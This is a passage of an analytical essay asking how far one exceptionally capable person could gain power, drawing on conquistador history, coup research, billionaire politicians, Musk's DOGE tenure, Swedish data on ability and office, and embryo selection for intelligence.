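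Skeletons from a cemetery near Lima, probably of people who died in the 1536 rising, suggest that the Spaniards' native allies did much of the fighting. Archaeologists who examined them, quoted in Pringle (2010), *Francisco Pizarro's Forgotten Army?*, found that most of the head injuries from around the time of death probably came from native weapons such as maces and clubs, and only a few from Spanish ones. Pringle notes that Spaniards might have picked up native clubs, but thinks Spanish chroniclers probably understated the number of allies to make themselves look better.

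The Spaniards could also lose allies through cruelty. The chief of Tarama sent two envoys to offer 300 warriors to Hernando de Soto, one of Pizarro's captains. De Soto suspected them for no good reason, tortured them, and sent them home mutilated. Bravo Guerreira thinks this explains why people farther along the road became hostile. The invulnerable man would run a similar risk whenever he punished someone to frighten others.

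### Steel, horses and smallpox

After Kokotajlo's talk, an audience member suggested that Spanish armour had given its wearers something like godlike power, because Aztec weapons could not get through it. Kokotajlo thought this was exaggerated. Many Spaniards had swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Many also died in battle, and the whole force was nearly destroyed several times.

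Others think he underrates the technology. A military historian quoted under his essay puts native American armies thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia. The historian thinks any one of horses, steel or disciplined formations would have given almost any Old World army an overwhelming advantage. Horses may have mattered most, since the people of Mexico and Peru had no experience of stopping a cavalry charge. They did learn, though, and in Peru they dug traps for the horses, flooded the ground, and chose places to fight that riders could not reach.

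Kokotajlo also asked whether 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home. He doubted it, even though they would have known the region much better than the Spaniards did. He credited the rest of the Spaniards' success to strategy and diplomacy, which they had practised in earlier conquests. He added that their claim to represent a powerful distant state may have been crucial in first getting them an audience.

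Matthew Barnett, Kokotajlo's main critic in the comments, argued that smallpox defeated the Aztecs and Incas and that the Spaniards merely took advantage of it. When most of a population dies, he said, the chain of command collapses, so the survivors are much weaker than a group of their size would normally be. He pointed out that Africans had immunity to Old World diseases, and that Europeans failed to conquer most African states until the late nineteenth century, although some of those states had no better technology than the Incas.

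Kokotajlo replied that even a tenth of the Aztec population would have outnumbered the Spaniards by about a thousand to one. He added that the disease killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that it arrived only after Cortés had held the capital. He conceded for a while that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", but changed his mind after reading three history books. His third example was the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Europeans and helped Portugal seize key ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. No epidemic helped Albuquerque, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Barnett answered that taking ports is much less than conquering a civilisation.

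The timing supports Kokotajlo's account of Cortés's first months in the capital, though the siege that decided the war came after the epidemic. Barnett is more convincing about Peru, where disease killed the emperor and started the civil war. Disease probably helped the Spaniards even more after they had won, because it left their former allies too weak to challenge them.

Most of the advantages in these cases came from organisations. Spanish and Portuguese shipyards, smiths and horse breeders supplied the equipment, and reinforcements kept arriving. Most of Grunberg's 2,100 conquistadors did not sail with Cortés. According to EBSCO, the Spanish crown gave Pizarro the titles of governor and captain-general in 1529, three years before he met Atahualpa.

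The later careers of Cortés and Pizarro suggest that little of their power was personal. Royal officials removed Cortés from the government of Mexico in 1526, and he spent much of the rest of his life petitioning the king. In 1541, supporters of a former partner broke into Pizarro's house in Lima and stabbed him to death. Invulnerability would have protected Pizarro from the attack, but the king could still have appointed another governor.

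### Coups and the belief that they will succeed

The invulnerable man would face a modern state with a standing army, and the army's own officers are the people who most often seize such states by force. For *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed participants, many of them in Ghana, for about 300 hours. About half of the attempts failed.

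Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which everyone wants to make the same choice as everyone else. Most officers are not involved when a coup starts. They may have political opinions, but they also want to avoid a battle within the army and, above all, ending up on the losing side. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, they can hardly tell whether the coup will succeed, and choosing wrongly is extremely dangerous. So they try to guess what other officers will do. If most of them expect the coup to succeed, they join it or stay in their barracks, and it succeeds.

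Plotters often seize the radio station first, although it has almost no military value, because a broadcast lets every garrison hear that the government has fallen and know that the others have heard it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and private telephone calls would not create it. Senior officers can create it more easily because they can summon other commanders to a meeting or send orders through normal channels. Their coups succeed considerably more often than those of junior and middle-ranking officers.

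The Soviet coup of August 1991, one of Singh's cases, shows how plotters with nearly all the weapons can lose. The plotters included the defence minister, the interior minister, the prime minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. On 18 August they cut off the telephones at President Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday house in Crimea, and a delegation demanded that he declare a state of emergency. He refused, and they confined him to the house. Early the next morning, state television announced that Gorbachev was ill and that an emergency committee had taken charge. Hundreds of tanks entered Moscow.

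But the plotters had not arrested Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, the largest Soviet republic. He drove to the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank outside, and read a statement that the coup was illegal. That evening, the committee gave a press conference at which the hands of its acting president, Gennady Yanayev, trembled. The main television news then showed Yeltsin on the tank, so millions of people, including army officers, learned that he was openly defying the committee and was still free.

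A few tank crews moved over to protect the parliament, and a large crowd gathered around it. The plotters planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August, but officers in the KGB's special forces were unwilling to attack, and several generals held back. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. The next morning, the defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow, and the authorities began arresting the plotters early on 22 August.

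Nearly the opposite had happened in Ghana on 4 June 1979. Jerry Rawlings, a junior air force officer with no unit under his command, was in custody and on trial for a mutiny that had failed three weeks earlier. Soldiers freed him and took him to the national radio station, where he announced that the ranks had taken over. Loyal troops fought back, and the station changed hands during the day, but by evening the government had fallen. Rawlings's speeches at his trial had made him a hero to ordinary soldiers, and this personal advantage worked because those soldiers already had guns and were angry with their generals.

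The invulnerable man would have trouble imitating either side. Capozza's *When Coups Win* models a coup as a coordination problem within an elite, where influence comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power. A larger crowd adds nothing by itself. The man is better than any weapon and could walk into the presidential palace, but he has no command, and no colonel's career depends on him.

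Capozza also explains why about half of all coups succeed. Plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of execution, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept and is a poor measure of the strength of the governments they attack. An invulnerable plotter doesn't face that risk, so he could attempt a coup at much worse odds and, if it failed, try again the following month. His accomplices could still be executed, though, and each failure would make it harder to find new ones.

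Coup statistics provide almost no evidence about people outside the state. Powell and Thyne (2011), who compiled a widely used list of coups, count an attempt only if the perpetrators belong to the state apparatus. Mercenaries are closer to the invulnerable man's position. In May 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard landed in the Comoros, a group of islands in the Indian Ocean with a few hundred thousand people, and overthrew the president with about 50 men. He reinstated an earlier president and, as commander of the presidential guard, was one of the most powerful men in the country until 1989. When he took the islands again in 1995, France sent troops and removed him within days. A small group of armed outsiders can therefore control a very small, poor state if no stronger state intervenes.

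### Billionaires in office

Great wealth is probably the largest advantage that one person can legally own in a modern society. *Billionaire Politicians* (Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts, 2023) examined the political careers of 2,072 people on the Forbes list of billionaires. Of these, 242 (11.7 per cent) had sought or held formal political office, and all but eight of the 242 had held it. The study left out 37 people who had been politicians before they became rich.

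Billionaires also won 158 of the 198 direct elections they entered, or 80 per cent. The researchers suggest that this is because they can pay for expensive campaigns, many of them own media companies, and they can choose when and where to run. But billionaires who expect to lose can decide not to run, just as plotters can put off a coup they expect to fail, so we can't infer from the 80 per cent how the other 1,830 would have done. Michael Bloomberg, however, spent about $1 billion on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries and won only American Samoa.

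About 29 per cent of billionaires in autocracies had sought or held office, compared with about 5 per cent in democracies and 3.7 per cent in the United States. None of Japan's 33 billionaires or Australia's 32 had done so. The researchers think that rich people in democracies can usually get what they want by funding candidates and lobbying, whereas those in autocracies often take office to protect their property or show loyalty to the ruler. Many of China's billionaires sit in national assemblies that have little power, so a seat there may be a sign of dependence on the ruler.

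Mikhail Khodorkovsky, once the richest man in Russia, fell out with Vladimir Putin's government. The police arrested him in 2003, and after ten years in prison he had only a small part of his fortune left. Jeff Bezos, by contrast, became the richest man in the world while his newspaper, the *Washington Post*, was criticising President Trump. A fortune consists mostly of legal claims on companies, so unlike an invulnerable body, it is safe only while courts and officials uphold those claims.

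An army can overthrow even a billionaire who heads the government. The telecoms billionaire Thaksin Shinawatra became prime minister of Thailand in 2001, and by Kalyanpur's count, 13 of the country's 100 richest people joined his administration. The Thai army overthrew him in September 2006 while he was in New York for a United Nations meeting.

### Elon Musk in Washington

Elon Musk is a good test of how much power wealth can buy in a strong state, because he was the richest person in the world when he entered politics. He spent roughly $290 million, about a thousandth of his fortune, supporting Donald Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election. Soon after the election, as Good Authority reported, Trump named him to co-lead a new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) with the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy, who left almost immediately.

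Musk quickly gained a great deal of power over the federal government. In early 2025 his staff entered one federal agency after another, got access to their computer systems, and cancelled contracts. They helped close the US Agency for International Development, which Congress had funded for decades. More than 150,000 federal employees accepted an offer to resign in return for several months' pay.

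Musk's orders worked only while officials believed the president backed them. On 22 February 2025, federal employees received an email asking what they had accomplished in the past week, and Musk announced that failure to answer would count as resignation. The FBI, the State Department and the Pentagon told their staff not to reply. On 24 February, the government's personnel office told agencies that answering was voluntary. In March, Trump told his cabinet that department heads, not Musk, would decide whom to dismiss.

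Judges also blocked some of DOGE's actions, though higher courts later allowed several of them. Musk had originally talked of cutting $2 trillion from annual spending. By April 2025 he was predicting savings of $150 billion, and total federal spending still rose that year. Musk and groups linked to him also spent more than $20 million on an election for the Wisconsin supreme court, but their candidate lost by ten points.

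Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and attacked Trump's main tax and spending bill, which Congress passed anyway. Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the capsule that carries American astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. Tesla's shares fell by about 14 per cent that day. Each man could seriously harm the other, but the capsule gave Musk leverage only because he controlled a company with thousands of engineers. In July he announced a new political party, but he had largely dropped the idea by the autumn.

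He kept some of his influence. By November 2025 he was dining at the White House again, and in December the Senate confirmed his associate Jared Isaacman as head of NASA. Trump had withdrawn Isaacman's nomination in May but later revived it. In January 2026 Musk gave $10 million to support a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky. DOGE, however, no longer existed as a centralised body, the head of the personnel office told Reuters in November 2025. The effects of the cuts have lasted longer. According to Truthdig's *The Global Rise of the Billionaire Politician*, political appointees and outside advisers have more influence because the permanent civil service is smaller.

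Musk's money was his own, but his authority over officials came from Trump, who could withdraw it. On the scale from personal safety to world domination, Musk had wealth and a lot of political influence, and for a few months he held a small part of the power to rule a state. The invulnerable man could probably reach a similar position by making himself useful to a president. He would be harder to dismiss, but cabinet secretaries could still tell their staff not to answer his emails.

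### The failures and the older states

People remember Cortés because he won, but other conquistadors failed. Asked about them, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or something similar. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four people from that march survived. De Soto, who had mutilated the envoys in Peru, landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men and much the same equipment as Pizarro. He found no empire to capture, made enemies almost everywhere, and died of a fever by the Mississippi three years later.

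Kokotajlo argues that luck can't explain three great conquests by men from the same small region within a few decades. That seems right, but the cases are not independent. Pizarro talked to Cortés before setting out and, like him, seized the ruler. The records of coups and billionaires' campaigns for office are better evidence because they include failures as well as successes, but they still omit plots that police broke up before any attempt and billionaires who decided not to run after seeing the polls.

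The Aztec and Inca empires also differed from modern states in ways that helped an invader. Many of their subject peoples had their own leaders, warriors and memories of independence, so Cortés could gain a whole army by making a deal with one city. Few modern provinces have an army to offer an invader. News also travelled much more slowly. Eleven years after Tenochtitlan fell, Atahualpa had apparently never heard of it, and he let the Spanish get close enough to seize him, as Moctezuma had. News of the invulnerable man's first hostage would spread within minutes, and other governments would start hiding their leaders that day.

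The historical cases may understate an invulnerable man's chances, because no conqueror on record has had that advantage. The Aztecs nearly killed Cortés several times, and the Soviet plotters lost their nerve partly because they feared what would happen to them if they failed. An invulnerable man could survive mistakes that would have ended either attempt.

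## Statistics on gifted, strong and high-ranking people

Histories of conquest are poor evidence of how much personal ability helps, because nobody tested the intelligence of Cortés or of the equally able men who stayed at home. Sweden has much better data. For decades, its armed forces measured the intelligence, strength and height of nearly every man at about age 18. The state also records everyone's job and income, so researchers can compare these measurements with the men's later jobs and incomes.

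The examination took two days. A written test measured reasoning, vocabulary, and spatial and technical understanding. A psychologist interviewed each man to judge how responsible, outgoing, persistent and emotionally stable he was. Both the test and the interview were scored from 1 to 9, where 5 is average and each step is half a standard deviation. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people differ. It equals 15 points on an IQ scale, and about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above average.

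### How many people could do the top job

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) matched the test results of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 with company records for 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point in those years, and 148 ran a large one, with assets of more than $1.3 billion. The median large-company chief executive had scored higher than 83 per cent of men on the intelligence test and 92 per cent in the interview, and he was taller than 74 per cent. He ranked above 95 per cent on a combined measure of the three traits, weighted by how well each predicted who became a chief executive.

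The top 5 per cent of the 1.27 million men on this mix of traits is more than 60,000 men. Half of the 148 chief executives, or 74, were in that group, so about 1 in 800 of its members ran a large company, compared with 1 in 8,600 of all men. Almost all the men in the group therefore did not get the job, although they were about ten times as likely to get it as men overall.

Many of the 60,000 may not have wanted to run a large company. Of the 54,000 whose occupations were known, 18,000 were in corporate management, including 3,610 who ran smaller companies. Those 18,000 amount to more than 100 suitable managers for every large company. The true ratio is lower, because the youngest men were only 32 in 2010 and the data leave out banks and insurers. But even with three times as many top jobs, there would be 40 suitable managers for each.

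The study also gives the distribution of scores among chief executives and among all men. The table shows a man's chance of running a large company at each score, calculated from these distributions.

| Score at 18 | Chance, by intelligence score | Chance, by interview score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 700 |
| 8 | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 7 | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 5,900 |
| 6 | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 8,900 |
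| 5 | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 190,000 | 1 in 55,000 |
| 1 to 3 | None of 256,000 men | None of 235,000 men |

The chance of running a large company rises all the way up both columns, so there is no sign here that a man can be too clever for the job. But most of the advantage of intelligence comes from being clearly above average. Men who score 7 on the intelligence test are seven times as likely to hold the job as men who score 5, while men who score 9 are less than twice as likely as men who score 7. On the interview, men who score 9 are more than eight times as likely as men who score 7. The top row is based on only 25 and 33 chief executives, so these ratios are rough.

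The three traits explain little of what happens after a chief executive is appointed. Large-company chief executives earned about 12 times as much as other men, and adjusting for all three traits reduces the ratio only to just under 10. Among chief executives in general, the traits account for about 7 per cent of the variation in company size and almost none of the differences in how they managed.

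### Whether ability levels off among top earners

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the intelligence and wages of about 59,000 Swedish men. Average intelligence rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay. In a University of Amsterdam news release (2023), the researchers suggested that luck and social background probably matter a great deal at the top.

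In the Swedish data, the share of men who score 9 on the test drops steeply within the top 3 per cent of earners. The test's ceiling can't explain this drop. A score of 9 goes to the top 4 per cent, which includes both bright students and once-in-a-generation geniuses, so having many geniuses among the highest earners would hardly raise their average score. The ceiling could therefore make scores level off as earnings rise, but not fall.

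It is less clear whether the plateau exists outside Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with 336,000 Finnish conscripts and found no plateau. Average ability rose increasingly steeply towards the top of the earnings distribution, and 29 per cent of the men in the highest 1 per cent of earners had the top score. The shape of the curve barely changed when Terviö used a much finer score calculated from the separate parts of the test, so the nine-point scale probably doesn't explain the difference between the two countries. He called the difference a mystery. His note was a preliminary draft. His wage data also recorded the same figure for everyone in the top 1 per cent, so they can't show how ability varies with earnings within that group.

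The Finnish and Swedish findings disagree less than they seem to. The average Finn in the top 1 per cent of earners was at about the 80th percentile for intelligence, a little under one standard deviation above the mean. Swedish top earners were about one standard deviation above the mean, as were the 148 chief executives, most of whom earned more than 99.9 per cent of men. In both countries, the best-paid men are clearly brighter than average, but a large part of the population is at least as bright.

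### Politicians

Income is an imperfect measure of power, so studies of elected officials are more directly relevant. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) examined everyone who ran for Sweden's parliament or municipal councils between 1982 and 2010, more than 200,000 people. It had intelligence test scores only for men born between 1951 and 1980. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament 0.84, a level that about one Swedish man in five reaches.

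Scores rose at each step, from unelected candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Some economists had predicted the opposite, because able people can earn more elsewhere and so give up more by going into politics. Family background doesn't explain much of politicians' higher scores. The gap in intelligence between elected politicians and their siblings was 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the population. Politicians' fathers also had incomes close to those of the population as a whole.

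Swedish mayors have real power, since municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP. The mayors' test scores matched those of chief executives of companies with 25 to 250 employees, who earn much more. But Sweden may be unusually favourable to clever candidates. Parties decide the order of candidates on the ballot and pay for most of the campaign, so a clever person without money or connections can do well. In a country where candidates need rich donors or a famous surname, intelligence probably helps less.

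Even in Sweden, the link between intelligence and occupational prestige weakens near the top. Linköping University (2023), which employs one of the wage study's researchers, reports that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament are unrelated to differences in their intelligence.

### Why the cleverest people do not rule

About 53,000 men in the chief executive study had the top score for intelligence. Roughly 7,600 of them were engineers and 2,600 were doctors, while 25 ran a large company.

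One reason is that clever people often want to do something else. In 2014 the psychologists David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 Americans who had been in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning at 13. About four decades later, around 4 per cent had tenure at major research universities, and a little over 2 per cent were top executives at large or well-known companies. Both figures are far above the national average, but nearly all of the group had less prestigious jobs. Adams and colleagues doubt that preferences are the full explanation, because they found so many suitable men already working as managers.

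Leading people also takes abilities that an intelligence test doesn't measure. When interview scores, intelligence and height were weighted to best predict who became a chief executive, the interview counted for 58 per cent, intelligence for 31 and height for 12. Dal Bó and colleagues found that academic economists and political scientists had some of the highest intelligence scores and some of the lowest leadership scores of the groups they compared.

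The people who choose a leader may also not pick the cleverest candidate. In 2017 John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton compared the IQs of 379 managers, mostly in Europe, with colleagues' ratings of their leadership. The ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. Simonton's explanation is that a leader who is much cleverer than the group becomes hard to follow. The Swedish chief executives show no such decline, so the effect may be limited to how colleagues see their immediate boss, since a board of directors can hire someone the staff find hard to follow.

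Luck matters too. Adams and colleagues mention early connections, or a good internship that puts one person ahead of an equally talented rival. These small advantages can grow, because the person who is promoted first also gets the experience needed for the next promotion.

The simplest reason may be that high offices remain scarce however much personal ability grows. Sweden's parliament, for example, has 349 seats. If every Swede's intelligence rose by a standard deviation, the country would probably be richer and better at science, but it would still have 349 seats in parliament and one prime minister.

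### Strength, height and status

The invulnerable man's gift is physical, and the Swedish army also measured muscle strength, using tests of the knees, elbows and grip. Chief executives of large companies averaged 5.75 on the army's nine-point scale, compared with 5.65 for all men, a difference of about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Chief executives of small companies were slightly stronger, at 5.98. Among chief executives with similar intelligence, interview scores and height, an extra standard deviation of strength was associated with about 2 per cent more pay. The corresponding figure for intelligence was about 13 per cent.

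Large-company chief executives did, however, have better endurance at 18, scoring about 0.7 standard deviations above average on an exercise bicycle. This may reflect discipline or a comfortable upbringing more than any direct benefit of endurance to their careers.

Strength plays a larger role in experiments. The psychologist Aaron Lukaszewski and colleagues (2016) photographed men and measured their strength, then showed the pictures to Americans and told them to imagine the men as new employees of a consulting firm. The raters expected the stronger men to be better leaders and thought they deserved higher status, but did not think they were more intelligent. When the researchers edited the photographs to put a man's head on a stronger body, his ratings improved.

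There are two main theories of why strength might bring rank. One is that people submit to a strong man because he could hurt them. The other is that they promote him because they expect him to be useful, for instance in settling quarrels or standing up to outsiders. Lukaszewski favours the second theory. In Oklahoma State University's *5 reasons physically formidable men rule the world*, he says the group willingly gives strong men status in return for what they provide. His raters gave no extra status to strong men who seemed likely to use their strength selfishly.

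*Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020), a wider test, reached a similar result. It compared how well four traits predicted a person's status: the ability and the willingness to benefit others, and the ability and the willingness to harm them. The ability and willingness to benefit others were the better predictors.

In *Dominance in humans*, Zeng disputes the conclusion that fear hardly matters. A dominant person can keep his rank by intimidation, and others give him what he wants while resisting where they can. Zeng reviews evidence that intimidation still brings people influence, even when nobody admires them.

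These findings are easier to reconcile than the debate suggests. People rating photographs of strangers are in no danger, so their answers show whom they would choose to follow, not whom they would obey if threatened. A man can also get his way through fear without anyone thinking he deserves it, as a mugger does.

Strength also seems to give little advantage in conflicts where nobody can use it. PsyPost's *Being big and strong counts for little in non-physical conflicts, study says* describes an experiment in which two players each started with 225 units and lost one for every second they stayed in the game. The player who held out longer won an extra 100 units. Players expected stronger-looking opponents to be more aggressive, but this had no significant effect on how they played. They never met face to face, though, and a strong opponent in the same room might have affected their play.

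Height is more clearly linked to rank than muscle is. The 148 chief executives averaged 183.5 centimetres, compared with 179.1 for all men. An extra centimetre went with about the same increase in a man's chance of becoming a chief executive as 0.9 of an IQ point. Erik Lindqvist, who used the same army records, reported in 2012 that an extra ten centimetres raised a man's chance of being a manager by 2.2 percentage points. At least half of this was because taller men also tended to score better on the other tests. In American presidential elections, Gert Stulp and colleagues (2013) found that taller candidates won more of the popular vote but were not significantly more likely to win the presidency.

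Strength can help a man gain rank if people think he will use it for their benefit, but nobody in these studies was strong enough to gain much rank without their approval. The invulnerable man would probably make an excellent first impression. Following the Anonymus Iamblichi's advice to side with the laws would help him maintain that impression, because people would see his strength as protection. If he started injuring ministers, he would lose this goodwill and have to rely on fear alone.

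### What one person changes once in charge

Ability predicts high office only loosely, so leaders might be interchangeable. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) tested this with 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. Such deaths rarely have anything to do with the state of the economy, so if leaders made no difference, economic growth should have changed no more around these deaths than at other times in the same countries.

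It changed more. The researchers compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, and the variance of the change was 31 per cent higher than chance would produce. This figure gives an estimate of how much leaders matter. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so chance alone would give the difference between two five-year averages a variance of

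2 × 6² / 5 = 14.4

The extra 31 per cent of variance is about 4.5. If the old and new leaders' qualities are unrelated, each contributes half of that, or 2.25, and the square root of 2.25 is 1.5. A leader one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. After ten years, the economy is 16 per cent larger than it would have been under an average leader.

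The effect was 2.1 percentage points a year for the 29 autocrats in the sample, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among the autocrats, Jones and Olken found a strong effect for the nine who ruled without political parties and none for the 15 whose countries had them. Autocrats without a legislature also made more difference than those with one.

China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9 per cent a year after his death in 1976. Mozambique's output shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, then grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. Either case could be a coincidence, and the overall result depends on a small number of deaths. The study included only 22 democratic leaders, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

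"Quality" here means only a leader's effect on growth. Jones and Olken had no test scores for the leaders, so their result shows how much a leader can affect growth, whatever his talents. It doesn't show that leaders got what they wanted, since Mao did not intend to make China grow slowly. An autocrat can do a country enormous harm by accident, and so could an invulnerable man with ordinary knowledge who took over its government.

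Inflation shifted after autocrats died, but Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars and no strong evidence of one in government spending or trade. An autocrat may be able to change the money supply by giving orders to a single central bank, whereas spending and trade involve far more people. The leaders of the poorest countries also had no detectable effect on growth. Jones and Olken speculate that some of these states were too weak to carry out a leader's wishes. Only 15 deaths fall into this group, but the explanation fits a ruler's need for capable cooperators.

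Together with the Swedish data, this suggests that holding a powerful post adds more to a person's power than any ordinary difference in talent does. A man of average ability who inherits an autocracy without political parties can change the country's growth rate, while Swedish men with the highest intelligence score have a 1 in 2,100 chance of running a large company.

### Beyond the human range

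All the people in these studies fall within a narrow range. If intelligence follows a bell curve, the cleverest person alive is only about six standard deviations above average. The strongest men in the world can lift a little over 500 kilograms from the floor, while the invulnerable man's job at the power station would take about 30,000 times as much force. Patterns found within this range may not continue outside it, a problem called *restricted range*.

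Restricted range can also hide a strong effect within a selected group. Height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players score the most points, although hardly anyone of average height turns professional. Similarly, intelligence may not distinguish judges from members of parliament because both groups have already been selected for similar ability.

The pattern might continue at higher scores. Between intelligence scores of 7 and 9, a man's chance of running a large Swedish company rises by a factor of about 1.55 for each standard deviation. If it kept rising at that rate, a man ten standard deviations above average, with an IQ of 250, would have a chance of about 1 in 70. By the same calculation, a man about seven standard deviations above average on the interview score would be nearly certain to have the job. Neither figure is a serious forecast, but together they show that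 the result depends heavily on which ability someone has and how far the trend is extrapolated.

Some evidence suggests that extra intelligence still matters at the top of the human range. In *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, Stewart-Williams quotes research on adolescents in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning, which found that differences within that group predicted their educational, occupational and creative achievements decades later. This is good evidence against the idea that extra IQ above some modest level makes no difference. But the outcomes were mostly things like degrees and careers, which are closer to capability than to power over others.

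A large enough gap could also change the pattern completely. Differences in how high people can jump don't predict who escapes from prison, because the world record is 2.45 metres and prison walls are usually at least twice that. A prisoner who could jump ten metres could escape easily, but data on ordinary jumpers would not show this. Similarly, a player in the coalition model can go from controlling nothing to controlling everything once he outweighs all his rivals combined. A researcher who had seen only players just below that threshold would wrongly conclude that power was useless.

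The invulnerable man has certainly passed one such point. Police can arrest the strongest man in Sweden, but they couldn't arrest someone who walked through walls. The statistics are therefore almost worthless for predicting his personal safety, though they are more useful for judging whether he could govern. Ability and office are so loosely linked mainly because posts are few and other people choose who fills them. Both reasons would apply however strong he was, unless he could do without other people altogether.

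For intelligence, the equivalent point would be the ability to do the work of a whole government alone, or to persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Nobody in the Swedish records came close to either, and selecting embryos for intelligence would raise a child's intelligence only slightly, within the existing range. The data therefore can't show whether such a point exists for a mind, a question people now ask mainly about AI. They do give good reason to doubt that someone who was merely the cleverest person in the country would end up running it.

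## How far people can actually be enhanced

The smartest person alive is about 90 IQ points above average, so a method would have to add more than 90 points to take an average person beyond the human range. No method available in 2026 comes close. Embryo selection, which companies now sell for intelligence as well as health, adds about 7 points by one seller's own calculations.

### How embryo selection works

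Couples who have in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produce several embryos but want only one child. According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, doctors used to pick whichever embryo looked healthiest, and later began testing for severe disorders such as Down syndrome. Now a company can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a *polygenic score*, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

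Embryo selection doesn't change any DNA, which is why Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* objects to the marketing phrase "genetic optimization". Parents can only choose among the embryos they have, and these differ only so much because they are all full siblings.

The average gain from taking the top-scoring embryo, in IQ points, is roughly

gain = 15 × r × m / √2

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and r is the correlation between the score and intelligence. The number m is how far the best of several random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand. The √2 is there because siblings' scores have about half the variance of strangers' scores.

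Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published the best-known early estimates in 2014. They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which requires a score that explains half of the variation in intelligence. Choosing the better of two embryos would then add about 4 points, and choosing the best of a thousand would add about 24. No score has been that accurate. With the scores available around 2019, choosing among the embryos from a typical IVF cycle would have added about 2.5 points on average.

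### What the companies now offer

Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus sell polygenic embryo selection, according to Live Science (2026). *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Herasight has claimed a gain of roughly 6 to 9 IQ points. UC Davis quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that customers pay up to $50,000 for services that include IQ predictions.

Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* summarises figures that Nucleus published in September 2026. The company's model uses about 7 million genetic variants. In a test on roughly 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British medical database, it explained about 19 per cent of the variation in intelligence. Among ten embryos, Nucleus expects a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest and lowest scorers. The gain from selection is the 7.2 points between the highest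 scorer and the average, because parents who didn't select could expect an average embryo.

The formula gives almost the same answer, and it also shows how little extra embryos would help.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the score explains half the variation, as Shulman and Bostrom assumed | Gain if it explains 19 per cent, as Nucleus reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 7.1 points |
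| 100 | 18.8 points | 11.6 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 15.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 36.5 points | 22.5 points |

A polygenic score can seem more predictive than it is when researchers test it on unrelated people. Clever parents may pass on both genes and a house full of books, so part of the score's correlation with ability may come from the books. That part doesn't help in choosing between embryos with the same parents. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) therefore tested a commercial score on 4,642 pairs of siblings. Its correlation with a short reasoning test was 0.41 among people in general and 0.36 within families, so most of the predictive power remained.

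The researchers then adjusted for the unreliability of the test, which has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. When people take it twice, their two scores have a correlation of only about 0.61. Correcting for this raises the within-family figure from 0.36 to 0.46, and the gain from choosing among ten embryos from 5.8 points to 7.4. The correction is standard and makes sense here, because parents care about the child's ability, not luck on a short test. However, the researchers kept parts of their method secret because the score belongs to a commercial product, and one of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless they disclosed those parts.

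### Why many scientists object

Nobody has measured the gain in children. All these figures come from applying data from adults to embryos, and *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* warns that prediction is much more complicated in embryos than in adults.

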